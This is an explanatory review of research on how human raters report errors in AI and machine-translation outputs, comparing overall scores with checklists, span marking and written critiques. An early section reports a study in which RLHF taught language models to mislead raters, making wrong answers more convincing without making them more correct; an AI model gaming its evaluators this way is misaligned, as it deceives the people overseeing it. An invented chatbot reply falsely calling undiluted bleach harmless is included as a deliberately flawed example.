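# Do human raters catch more errors when they mark or describe them than when they give one overall judgment?

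## How raters report errors and how missed errors are counted

AI developers pay people to judge their models' answers. These raters read a question and one or more answers to it, often under time pressure, and fill in a form. On the simplest form, they give a single verdict, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a choice between two answers. On more detailed forms, they tick off types of error, highlight the faulty words or explain what is wrong. Developers use the results to compare models and to train them, so an error that raters overlook can distort both. Whether raters overlook fewer errors with the detailed forms has to be measured, and the answer depends on what counts as catching an error.

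### Why a missed error can earn a reward

The main training method that relies on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard process. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show raters several answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and use those preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step doesn't check whether high-scoring answers are true. Lambert points out that even the answers raters prefer may be incorrect, since a rater picks the best of the answers shown and all of them may be wrong.

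RLHF is now one of several training methods. Developers reward correct results directly where a program can check them, as in much of mathematics, and AI models supply many of the preferences that once came from people. Human ratings are still used, and Lambert cites work that sends difficult cases to people and the rest to AI. Errors are presumably also hardest to see in the difficult cases.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and how much reward it earns in training. Training acts only on the reward. If raters approve wrong answers that sound authoritative, the reward model learns to score an authoritative tone highly, and the language model learns to use that tone whether or not its answers are correct.

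The researchers tested this with 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% on the reading questions and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. The reward model for the reading questions was built from public chatbot comparisons. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate a hurried human tester. Raters spent as long or slightly longer on the outputs produced after RLHF, so they had not become less careful. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often. The models were small and are now several generations old, so the percentages are dated, but the mechanism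 does not depend on model size.

The harm from a missed error depends on how many other raters also miss it. If one rater in ten overlooks a wrong date, the other nine outvote that rater, but if nearly all of them overlook it, hiring more raters won't correct the mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews evidence that flaws in a training signal can survive learning and grow stronger under optimization, and identifies flaws that raters share as the danger. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but low in bias, while AI preference data is the reverse, but this is reassuring only about errors that at least some raters catch.

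### One flawed answer in four formats

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get mould off bathroom tiles and receives this invented reply:

> Household bleach removes mould from tiles. The French chemist Claude Berthollet introduced chlorine bleaching in 1885. Swimming pools contain chlorine and people swim in them every day, so undiluted bleach cannot harm your skin. Spray it on, wait ten minutes and rinse.

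Berthollet did this work in 1785. The swimming-pool argument fails because the chlorine in pool water is extremely dilute. The reply also doesn't warn that bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with ammonia or an acidic cleaner, which many people keep in the same cupboard as bleach. A rater who caught all three flaws would record them in each format as follows.

| Format | Wrong date | Invalid inference | Missing warning |
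|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | Nothing specific: "2 out of 5" | The same 2 | The same 2 |
| Error checklist | "Contains a factual error: yes" | A "yes", if some question covers reasoning | A "yes", if some question covers safety or omissions |
| Span marking | "1885": factual, minor | "so undiluted bleach cannot harm your skin": logical, major | No words to highlight |
| Written critique | "Berthollet did this in 1785." | "Pool water is far weaker than bleach." | "Must say never to mix it with other cleaners." |

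An overall judgment is one score for the whole response or one choice between two responses. Developers often discard some of this information. Lambert describes early work in which raters rated their preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred.

An error checklist consists of yes-or-no questions about the whole response. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used ten error types, including factual error, self-contradiction, irrelevance and harmful content. The date and the false claim about skin both fall under factual error, so a rater who spotted only the date would give the same "yes" as one who spotted both. No item covers a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. One rater might count the missing warning as harmful content, while another might not.

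Span marking removes that ambiguity. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines a mark as a start point, an end point and a category, with a reason if the task calls for one. Translation evaluators usually add a severity rating. Kasner and colleagues say the method is poorly suited to omissions and recommend combining it with other methods.

In a written critique, raters say in their own words what is wrong, so they can mention what is missing from the answer. Critiques can also mark passages. In McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), each comment in a critique is attached to a quotation from the answer. Counting missed errors takes more work with critiques, because a second person has to read each one and decide whether it identifies the error in question. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate this on a scale from 1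 to 7.

Developers can also show raters an AI-written critique that describes possible errors. The critique changes what raters see and can be used with any of the four formats. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) groups critiques with other ways of using AI to help people evaluate AI.

### Four steps between a flaw and a verdict

A rater has to notice a flaw, decide that it is an error, report it, and count it in the verdict. The wrong date could be missed or left out at any of these steps. A rater who skims the history of bleach won't notice it. One who reads that part closely may not know the right year and, with a minute left, may assume the chatbot is correct. If the rater does know the year, the form may have only a box for a score. And a rater who reports the error may still give full marks, reasonably, because someone cleaning a mouldy bathroom doesn't need to know the history of bleach.

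Different formats can help at different stages of catching an error. A question about factual errors may prompt the rater to recheck the date. Hosking and colleagues also told their checklist raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, which helps raters decide whether a claim is wrong more than it helps them notice the claim. Having to explain an objection might make a rater work out why the swimming-pool argument fails, or it might discourage a rater who senses something wrong but cannot say what. Highlighting gives raters a way to record an error they have already noticed.

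Finding an error does not guarantee that it changes the overall judgment. Hosking and colleagues had one group fill in the checklist and a different group give overall scores to the same outputs, then estimated how much each reported error type lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered them much less. The second group may have overlooked those errors, or noticed them and not minded much. Because different people did the two tasks, it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

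### Detection rate, precision and false alarms

Take 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A rater flags 15, and 9 of those really are wrong.

- The **detection rate**, also known as recall, is the share of real errors that the rater reports: 9 of 20, or 45%.
- **Precision** is the share of reported errors that are real: 9 of 15, or 60%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound answers that the rater flags anyway: 6 of 80, or 7.5%.

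All three are necessary. A rater who flags every answer detects 100% of the errors, but with a precision of only 20%. Plain accuracy is misleading here, because the rater in the example gives the right verdict on 83 answers out of 100, and approving every answer unread would give the right verdict on 80.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same rater, with the same habits, judged a batch in which half the answers were wrong, precision would rise from 60% to about 86%. Precision can therefore differ widely between two studies with equally careful raters if wrong answers are more common in one study than in the other.

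Papers use different terms for missed errors. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the rater approved, which is a missed error in this report. Their figures for the reading questions imply that the detection rate fell from 53.3% to 29.8%. These rates are slightly overstated because they counted a rater who was exactly 50% confident as having rejected the answer.

Researchers must also choose whether to count answers or errors. A rater who flags the bleach reply scores one out of one if the unit is the answer, but possibly one out of three if the unit is the error. With span marking, researchers must also decide when a highlight matches a known error. Suppose the rater highlights the whole 75-character sentence about Berthollet, but the error is only the four characters "1885". *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza,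 2026) compares several rules for such cases. If only exact matches count, the rater has missed the error and raised a false alarm. Counting any overlap gives the rater a perfect score, but it would give the same score to someone who highlighted the entire reply. Perrella and colleagues prefer partial credit, which here gives full marks for detection and about 5% for precision.

### What an overall judgment reveals indirectly

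A score of 4 out of 5 for the bleach reply could come from a rater who saw the wrong date and took off a point, or from one who missed every error and disliked the style. An overall score doesn't include a list of reported errors to compare with the real ones. Perrella and colleagues note that when a score is calculated from marked errors, one false mark and one missed error can cancel out and leave the score correct. Researchers have to infer what overall judgments catch, and they have three ways to do it.

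One way to test whether raters catch an error is to have them score the flawed answer and a copy with only the error removed, then check whether the flawed answer's average score is lower. The size of the drop is hard to interpret. A gap of 0.1 points could mean that one rater in ten caught the error and deducted a full point, or that one in five caught it and deducted half a point. *Style Over Substance* (2023) used a related design, with correct answers alongside versions containing minor or major factual errors. It found that crowd workers gave the flawed versions similar ratings, which suggests that few of them were checking facts.

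Researchers can instead show raters the versions with and without the error side by side and ask which is better. Guessing alone yields 50%, so if 60% choose the clean version, the result is consistent with 20% seeing the error and the rest guessing. The error is also somewhat easier to find this way than in a single answer, because a rater who sees 1785 in one version and 1885 in the other knows where to look.

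The last test for missed errors is to look for flawed answers that received the top rating. McAleese and colleagues did this with ChatGPT training answers that raters had marked "flawless". A top rating is good evidence that an error did not affect the rater's verdict, especially if the rating means the answer has no faults. However, a lower rating does not show that the rater found any errors.

### Planted and natural errors

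Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find, and the surest way to know is to insert them deliberately. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug as if they had caught it in review, and check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They also collected natural errors, which the model had made on its own, from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault.

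McAleese and colleagues note that the two sets differ in difficulty. A person had already caught each natural bug, so that set leaves out every bug that nobody caught, and a detection rate measured on it will probably overstate how many bugs raters catch. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average, but they do not follow the pattern of mistakes that models make by themselves. An answer with a planted bug may also contain natural errors, and a rater who reports one appears to have raised a false alarm unless somebody checks.

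With answer keys, Wen and colleagues could identify natural errors that no rater had caught. Untimed readers had settled the right answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem had about 34 tests on average. Such keys show that an answer is wrong but not where the error is. Open-ended replies, like the one about bleach, have no answer key, so researchers rely on experts, who also miss errors. Hosking and colleagues checked a subset of their answers themselves and called the result an estimate of the true error rates.

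### Why agreement is not detection

Studies of rating often report agreement, or how often raters give the same verdict, as a sign of quality. Agreement is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing how many errors there are, but it is a poor measure of missed errors. Two raters who approve all 100 answers in the example agree perfectly and detect no errors. If each rater instead flags five answers, with only one in common, they still give the same verdict on 92.

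Hosking and colleagues report good agreement on factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect) among raters using a checklist. But in a second experiment, raters flagged such errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers' own check found them in 20.3%. These are overall rates from separate experiments, so they don't show which individual errors the raters missed.

Low agreement between raters is also hard to interpret. Perrella and colleagues took translations that several human evaluators had marked independently, treated one evaluator's marks as correct, and scored the others against them. The F-scores, which combine precision and detection rate, were between about 28 and 44 out of 100. Some of the disagreement must come from people drawing the boundaries of the same error differently. Some may come from real errors that only one person noticed, which the calculation counted as false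 alarms unless that person's marks were the ones treated as correct.

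## The case for a single overall judgment

There is a serious argument that an overall judgment is the best use of a rater's time, even though it doesn't record which errors the rater saw. Someone has to decide how good the response is, and a person who reads all of it can weigh a major error against a minor one and mark the response down for what it leaves out. The task also takes little training, so developers can recruit more raters and collect several judgments on each response, and individual mistakes should average out.

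### Training needs a verdict

Standard RLHF learns from which answer a rater preferred. A developer who collects highlights or critiques has to turn them into a preference before this training can use them, so it seems simpler to ask for the preference directly. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes comparison as the dominant evaluation method outside translation and gives the example of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two models' answers.

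This shows that raters must give a verdict, but it doesn't rule out asking them for more. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), translators highlighted the errors in a passage and then scored the whole passage from 0 to 100. A verdict alone doesn't show which errors a rater missed, since two raters can give the bleach reply the same score after catching different errors.

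### Weighing severity and omissions

If raters only mark errors, someone has to combine the marks into a score. Translation researchers often subtract five points for a major error and one for a minor error. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a passage with two major errors then scores −10, while the same passage printed twice scores −20, although the translation is no worse. A single misunderstanding can also count twice. In one of their examples, a machine translated "entered" as if it meant typing something in. The German verb it used has two parts, so the rater marked two errors.

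Kocmi and colleagues found that raters' overall scores matched an independent ranking by experts better than totals calculated from the errors the same raters marked. The overall scores put 94.9% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as the experts did. A subtler sense of severity probably doesn't explain the difference, because the weights that best predicted the overall scores were 1 for a minor error and 4.8 for a major one, almost exactly those in the standard formula.

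The same experiment offers some evidence about error detection. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words and had raters judge both the original and the damaged version. Raters gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases but highlighted the damage in only 56%, so they can lower a score for a problem they don't mark. The gap in detection is smaller than these figures suggest, because a rater who missed the damage might still score that version lower by chance. If that happened in half of the missed cases, raters noticed the damage about 72% of the time. They had also just searched the passage for errors to highlight, so the result doesn't show what they would have caught if asked only for a score. Professionals trained in more detailed error marking highlighted the same damage in 76% of cases.

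A better argument for judging the whole response is that it may help raters notice omissions. A rater who asks whether the bleach reply is safe to follow might notice the missing warning, while one looking for faulty words has nothing to highlight. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians agreed much more about relevance when they rated whole medical answers than when they rated single sentences, though they agreed poorly either way about whether an answer communicated risks.

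A small change to the form removes much of this advantage. Kocmi and colleagues printed the word "missing" after each translation for raters to highlight when something had been left out. Overall scores correlated more strongly with the number of these marks (−0.45) than with the number of minor errors (−0.20), so raters both reported omissions and penalised them. Omissions are easier to spot in translations, because raters can compare the translation with the original. Raters of a chatbot's reply have no list of what it should have included, whichever form they fill in.

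### Direct Assessment

Machine translation has the longest record of large-scale overall scoring. Until 2017, its main annual competition, WMT, ranked systems by asking people which translations were better. It then switched to Direct Assessment. In the version for crowd workers, a rater sees one machine translation below a human one and moves a slider, recorded as a number from 0 to 100, to show how well the machine translation expresses the same meaning. Both texts are in the rater's own language, so the rater doesn't need to know the source language. Raters score fluency separately, without seeing the human translation.

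The method can work even if some raters are careless. Each batch of 100 translations contains hidden checks, including copies with words deleted, and the organisers discard the work of anyone who doesn't reliably score the damaged copies lower than the originals. They then rescale each remaining rater's scores, so that harsh and lenient raters count equally, and average them.

A test of Direct Assessment repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation of translation between Spanish and English with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The reported cost was about $40 per system for each language direction and each quality judged. Raters took about half as long per translation as the original judges had taken with rankings. With equal numbers of judgments, the new scores revealed 3.5 to 4 times as many statistically significant differences between systems. The developers attributed this to random errors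 in individual scores canceling out over a large sample.

All of these claims are about cost or about telling systems apart. Only the hidden checks test whether raters notice errors, and those checks were easy. The developers deleted four words from a sentence of 9 to 15 words, and the rater could see a complete translation just above it. Even so, about half of the judgments of meaning failed quality control, leaving roughly 41,000 of 82,000. Some of the workers who failed were clicking at random to earn money quickly. Many people can do the task, then, but a developer has to pay for and throw away a lot of work to find them. Raters of chatbot answers also rarely have a correct answer on the screen to compare with.

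Random errors cancel out best in the average score of a whole system. Scoring a single translation requires several ratings of that translation. *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Baldwin and Mathur, 2015) addresses this problem. RLHF is closer to the single-translation case because it starts from verdicts on individual responses. Defenders can answer that overall scores are cheap enough to repeat. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that detailed marking by trained experts can cost about ten times as much per passage.

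### Scores against rankings

Direct Assessment beat ranking in translation, but scoring does not beat ranking for every kind of text or every question. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, compared the two on summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had four machine summaries and one reference summary. Some crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 7, while others ranked the five from best to worst without ties. The researchers ran both formats twice, once for coherence and once for repetition. Each study had 60 raters, with three people judging every summary and each person handling five articles.

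| Question and format | Agreement on individual summaries | Consistency of system averages |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, scores | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, scores | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Agreement here is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Steen and Markert measured consistency by repeatedly splitting the data into halves that shared no raters or articles, then checking whether the systems' average scores were similar in both halves. Individual raters disagreed a lot, but the averages were stable, much as the developers of Direct Assessment would predict.

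Ranking was more reliable than scoring for coherence and less reliable for repetition. Most summaries had no repetition, and Steen and Markert suspect that raters who had to rank near-identical summaries did so arbitrarily. They also took random portions of the data, added up the minutes raters had spent on each, and checked how closely each portion reproduced the full result. Ranking reached a given accuracy in less time for coherence, and scoring did so for repetition. When raters put in more time, ranking matched scoring on repetition because each set of rankings took less work.

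These results don't measure whether raters notice false statements, because the raters never saw the articles and couldn't check the facts. The repetition result may still point to a problem for anyone looking for rare errors. If most pairs of responses contain no error, raters forced to choose between them will mostly choose for other reasons.

Comparing answers might still help raters find errors, since a mistake in one answer can draw attention to the same mistake in another. Zouhar and colleagues give this as a reason to show several translations together. They tested the approach with professional translators, who marked errors and then gave scores. Showing three translations at once cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and made the scores more consistent between raters. But the translators marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9. The true number of errors was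 unknown, so the translators may have avoided false alarms or overlooked real errors.

### When more raters help

Averaging reduces errors that differ from rater to rater. If each score is typically off by 20 points at random, the average of 16 independent raters is typically off by only 5. But if every rater also scores a certain kind of flawed answer 10 points too high, adding more raters doesn't reduce that error.

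Choices between two answers work similarly. Suppose one of them contains an error, and 30% of raters notice it and choose the clean answer. The result then depends on how the other 70% choose. The table gives the chance that a majority chooses the clean answer.

| Raters who miss the error | 1 rater | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 65% | 76% | 94% |
| Choose the flawed answer 80% of the time | 44% | 39% | 27% |

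The first row shows the strongest case for a single overall judgment. A minority of raters who see the error can decide the vote, because everyone else's guesses cancel out. In the second row, the flawed answer appeals to raters for some other reason, perhaps its confident tone, and adding raters makes the outcome worse. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, which suggests that training can make the situation in the second row more likely.

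Written reports lose less information in this situation. If five raters each have an independent 30% chance of noticing the error, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. If only one does, that person's report can be checked, whereas a majority vote would override it. Pooling reports also collects everyone's false alarms, but it gives later raters something to work on. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had raters review and edit earlier error marks, and found that the marks improved mainly because the second pass caught errors that the first had missed.

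Translation provides an example of raters sharing a bias. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined WMT's 2020 results for Chinese to English. Crowd workers' Direct Assessment scores had ranked a professional human translation below all eight machine systems in the comparison. Six professional translators who gave overall scores from 0 to 6 ranked that translation and a second human one above every machine system, as did another six who marked each error in detail. The crowd workers' method may explain part of the original result, because they compared each text with a human translation and may have penalised correct wording that differed from it.

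That explanation doesn't apply to a second test, in which crowd workers saw the original text and used the same 0-to-6 scale as the professionals. For English to German, 276 crowd workers placed a deliberately reworded human translation fifth out of ten, with all ten scoring close together. The professionals placed it third, clearly above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. If so, adding a few hundred more crowd workers would have produced much the same ranking.

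Defenders of overall judgments can reply that these results count against the raters, not the format. The professionals also gave single scores, and these ranked the systems in mostly the same order as detailed marking did. Freitag and colleagues conclude that such scores seem sufficient for a competition like WMT. This is a good reply, but relying on professionals means giving up much of the claim that the task is easy enough for almost anyone. The agreement was also about whole systems. On individual passages, the professionals' scores correlated with the detailed marking at only about 0.5, and a correlation can't show which errors the scorers had seen.

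WMT has since stopped relying on overall scores alone, but it still collects them. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), professional raters used Error Span Annotation for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) chose the version of Error Span Annotation that shows several translations together. In both versions, raters first mark the errors and then give each translation a score from 0 to 100.

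## The case for making raters mark or describe each error

In WMT's current method, raters mark errors before they give a score because Kocmi and colleagues expected the marking to "prime" the score. A rater who has just searched a passage for mistakes, and can see them highlighted, can base the score on more than a general impression. A more ambitious hope is that raters who have to point to errors will find some that they would otherwise have missed.

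### How marking could improve detection

A rater who only has to score the bleach reply can confirm that bleach removes mould, notice the confident tone and choose 4 out of 5. Having to mark errors gives the rater a reason to go through the date, the swimming-pool sentence and the instructions one by one. Highlighting "1885" also commits the rater to saying that the date is wrong, which anyone can check, so the rater has a reason to look it up first. The rater can then judge the whole reply from the marks and rely less on how it sounded. Freitag and colleagues argue that any score already rests on errors the rater has identified, at least implicitly, so it is better to write those errors down.

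The least certain part of this account is that marking errors makes raters read carefully. A rater who leaves the middle of a reply unmarked may have studied it and found no errors, or may have skipped it. Some forms try to prevent skipping by requiring a verdict on every sentence, but a hurried rater can click through those too.

In *Lets use error annotations to evaluate systems!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2022) considers error marking by knowledgeable people the best way to evaluate a text when it is impossible to test whether the text helps someone do a real task. He thinks such tests are the best evaluation, but they are slow and expensive. He expects error marking to predict usefulness better than crowd workers' ratings do. In one project he cites, doctors marked errors in automatic summaries of medical consultations, and the number of errors they found correlated highly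 with the time needed to correct the summaries.

So error counts can measure something useful. But the doctors might have noticed the same errors if asked only for a rating. Reiter also compares knowledgeable people who mark errors with crowd workers who give ratings, so both the task and the people differ.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

The standard detailed scheme in translation research is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a professional translator reads a document beside its translation, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. A major error could confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but harmless. Translators can also mark a personal preference as "neutral", which doesn't affect the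 score.

Major errors have the usual weight of 5 and minor errors the usual weight of 1, except that minor punctuation errors count for 0.1. Suppose three translators mark a passage in which the machine mistranslated "chard" as "lard", a real mistake from Kocmi and colleagues' data.

| Error | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lard" for "chard" | Major, 5 | Major, 5 | Not marked |
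| Clumsy phrase | Minor, 1 | Not marked | Minor, 1 |
| Wrong quotation marks | Minor, 0.1 | Not marked | Not marked |
| Total | 6.1 | 5 | 1 |

The passage's score is the average across raters, about 4.0 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Rater C missed the worst error, which is visible in the marks but not in the average.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it kept the ranking of systems stable while still distinguishing between them. They also limited raters to five errors per passage so that long passages would not dominate. If a passage is too garbled to separate its errors, the rater gives it a single "non-translation" mark worth 25 points. These rules suit scoring better than measuring how many errors raters catch, because the marks can understate what a rater noticed. A rater who sees seven errors must leave two out, and when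 several errors occupy the same words, the rater must mark only the most severe.

### Scarecrow

MQM was built for translators, who have a source text to check against. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced Scarecrow, a scheme for ordinary readers of machine-written English. Crowd workers highlight the smallest span that contains a problem, even a single word, because researchers can later widen a mark but not narrow it. The workers then choose one of ten error types, rate the severity from 1 to 3 and explain the problem in writing.

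In pilot studies, most errors that workers marked were real, but each worker had only a low to moderate chance of spotting any given error. Dou and colleagues therefore had ten people mark each paragraph. They also compared each person's marks, word by word, with the combined marks of the other nine.

| Type | Meaning | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | Missing, extra or wrong words | 30% | 4% |
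| Off-prompt | Unrelated to the opening sentence, or contradicts it | 88% | 31% |
| Redundant | Repeats itself | 88% | 35% |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts itself | 51% | 9% |
| Incoherent | Confusing in some other way | 69% | 15% |
| Bad math | Wrong sums or conversions | 72% | 14% |
| Encyclopedic | A fact the reader knows is wrong | 22% | 3% |
| Commonsense | Conflicts with everyday knowledge | 17% | 2% |
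| Needs Google | The reader would have to look it up | 78% | 20% |
| Technical jargon | Requires expertise to understand | 61% | 12% |

These detection rates are probably too low, because the other nine people's marks include false alarms, and two people who spot the same error may highlight different words or choose different types. Even so, each worker missed much of what the others marked, despite having passed a demanding test, reading only a single paragraph and having instructions to mark its problems.

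The rate for encyclopedic errors is low partly because Dou and colleagues told workers not to look anything up and to mark doubtful claims as "Needs Google". This type therefore covers only errors that a worker could recognise from memory.

### Better raters or a better form?

Freitag and colleagues' re-examination of WMT's 2020 results is the best-known evidence for error marking. The original scores came from 115 crowd workers for Chinese to English, and from about 100 researchers and translators for English to German. When three professionals marked the errors in every passage using MQM, the rankings changed greatly. In English to German, the reworded human translation rose from last place to third, and one commercial system fell from fifth to ninth. In Chinese to English, the old and new rankings correlated negatively.

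The raters changed along with the form, and better raters may account for most of the apparent benefit of marking, since professionals who gave only overall scores produced mostly the same order as those who marked errors. The study did not test whether crowd workers would have done better with MQM, which is what a developer who cannot afford experts would most like to know.

Different groups of raters can give very different answers to the same question. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) asked people whether machine-written summaries of short stories were consistent with the stories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk approved 97% of the summaries, workers on the freelance platform Upwork approved 64%, and the researchers approved 45%.

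The number of errors found also depends on the raters, even when the marking scheme is the same. Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals with MQM experience to mark translations that another group had already marked with MQM. The new group found 0.53 errors per passage, while the earlier group had found 3.37. The interface and the order of the documents also differed, but Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the raters.

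### What a second pass finds

If marking made people read thoroughly, a second reading of the same text would reveal few new errors. Riley and colleagues tested this with professional translators who regularly use MQM. After the first round of marking, each translator received a marked translation and could delete, change or add marks. The earlier marks were sometimes the translator's own and sometimes a colleague's, but the translators didn't know which.

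| Second pass by | Language pair | Marks deleted | Marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | Chinese to English | 11% | 30% |
| The same person | English to German | 10% | 41% |
| Someone else | Chinese to English | 25% | 59% |
| Someone else | English to German | 21% | 55% |

For every 100 marks that raters made on a first pass through the Chinese-to-English translations, the same raters later deleted about 11 and added about 30, leaving 119. If all 119 are real errors, the first pass caught 89 of them, or 75%. When a different person did the second pass, the figure was about 56%. The true rates would be lower if both passes missed some errors, and higher if some of the additions were false alarms. The additions were not arbitrary, though, because the marks of separate groups of raters overlapped more after a second pass.

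Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found another sign of uneven attention. Two machine translations of the same text often contain the same error, and a careful rater should mark it in both. When professionals saw one translation at a time, they marked shared errors consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Showing the two translations side by side raised those figures to 68% and 79%. The same professionals also marked accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English texts that they had not marked before, although they did the side-by-side work a year later and may have become more practised.

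These experiments all used the same marking form but varied whether people got another look at the text or a second version to compare it with. Professionals who mark errors evidently miss many that they can recognise.

### Noticing more or recording more?

None of this shows whether marking makes people notice errors or only lets them record errors they had already noticed. A fair test would have similar raters judge the same texts with and without marking.

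Subbiah and colleagues came close to comparing the two methods directly. They first had four Upwork workers give each summary a single verdict, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected it. They then had three Upwork workers judge every sentence separately and write a reason for each one they rejected. In this second test, a summary failed if two workers rejected the same sentence. The failure rate was 36% with overall verdicts and 36.5% with sentence-by-sentence judgments.

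This result suggests that detailed forms may not uncover many more errors, but it isn't conclusive because the second rule was stricter. Under that rule, two workers who each found a different error would not have failed the summary, so individuals may have caught more errors than the total suggests. The two methods may also have failed different summaries.

The sentence-by-sentence check missed many errors. *LongEval* (2023) found that people agree more when they judge small parts of a summary than when they rate the whole, and Subbiah and colleagues' workers agreed almost perfectly (0.85). Yet the workers caught only 35 of the 60 faulty summaries that the researchers identified by combining several methods. The researchers caught 43 by giving each summary a single verdict and discussing their disagreements. They had more expertise than the workers, and the discussion must have helped, since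 all three researchers initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries.

Song and colleagues provide a closer comparison. The same professionals saw pairs of translations side by side and either marked every error or only chose the better translation. Both methods gave the same winning system in nine of ten comparisons. Raters called the translations equal somewhat more often when they didn't mark errors (18.6% of the time instead of 16.6% for Chinese to English, and 16.2% instead of 11.5% for English to German). Marking may have uncovered small errors that broke some ties, or raters may have seen those errors either way and thought them too small to justify a preference.

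The evidence for priming is also modest. Kocmi and colleagues compared raters' scores for individual passages with scores calculated from the earlier group's MQM marks. The correlations were 0.23 and 0.25 in two runs where raters marked errors before scoring, and 0.21 where raters scored without marking. Different people produced each set of scores.

Marking could lead raters to report fewer errors. Each highlight in MQM adds work because the rater has to choose its boundaries, category and severity. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that some of their MQM raters skipped minor errors to save time.

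On this evidence, asking raters to mark errors probably makes them notice a few more, but far fewer than better raters or a second pass would add. The clearer benefit is that later raters can build on the marks.

### Marking without explaining

If a rater suspects an error but can't explain it, a form that accepts a highlight alone can still record the suspicion, while a form that requires a reason may miss it. Error Span Annotation requires only a highlight and a severity. MQM also requires a category, and Scarecrow requires a category and a written explanation. Scarecrow's "incoherent" type lets workers label text that confuses them in a way they can't classify, but they still have to describe the problem.

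Explanations make marks easier to check. If a rater highlights the whole swimming-pool sentence without explaining why, a second person can't tell whether the rater objects to the claim about pools or the conclusion about skin. For *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in AI responses, two native speakers highlight and explain errors, then review each other's marks. The reviewer can keep a mark and correct its explanation, so a correct mark isn't discarded because the rater gave the wrong reason for it.

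None of these studies compared raters who had to explain their marks with similar raters who only highlighted. They therefore can't show how many suspected errors raters leave unmarked because they would have to explain them, or how many errors raters discover while trying to write an explanation.

### Errors that have no single location

Highlighting works well for a wrong date but less well for a contradiction, where each statement may look fine until the reader compares them. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, a shopping mall plans to furlough hundreds of employees, and the next sentence says it has no plans to restrict working hours. Scarecrow workers mark the contradictory words and then the earlier statement they conflict with.

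This makes it possible to record a contradiction, but the reader still has to notice it. Workers' detection rate was 9% for self-contradictions and 35% for repetition, although both involve two parts of the text. Repeated words are easy to recognise, while noticing a contradiction requires the reader to remember an earlier claim and see that it conflicts with a later one. The paragraphs were at most about 145 words long, so the two parts were never far apart. Contradictions are presumably harder to notice in longer responses.

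Professional translators have similar trouble. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared independent MQM markings of the same long passages. On a scale where 1 means that two raters' marks match perfectly, agreement was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.08 for inconsistencies and 0.01 for inconsistent terminology. The rarity of some errors partly explains the low agreement, since it was also only 0.04 for currency format errors, which are easy to locate.

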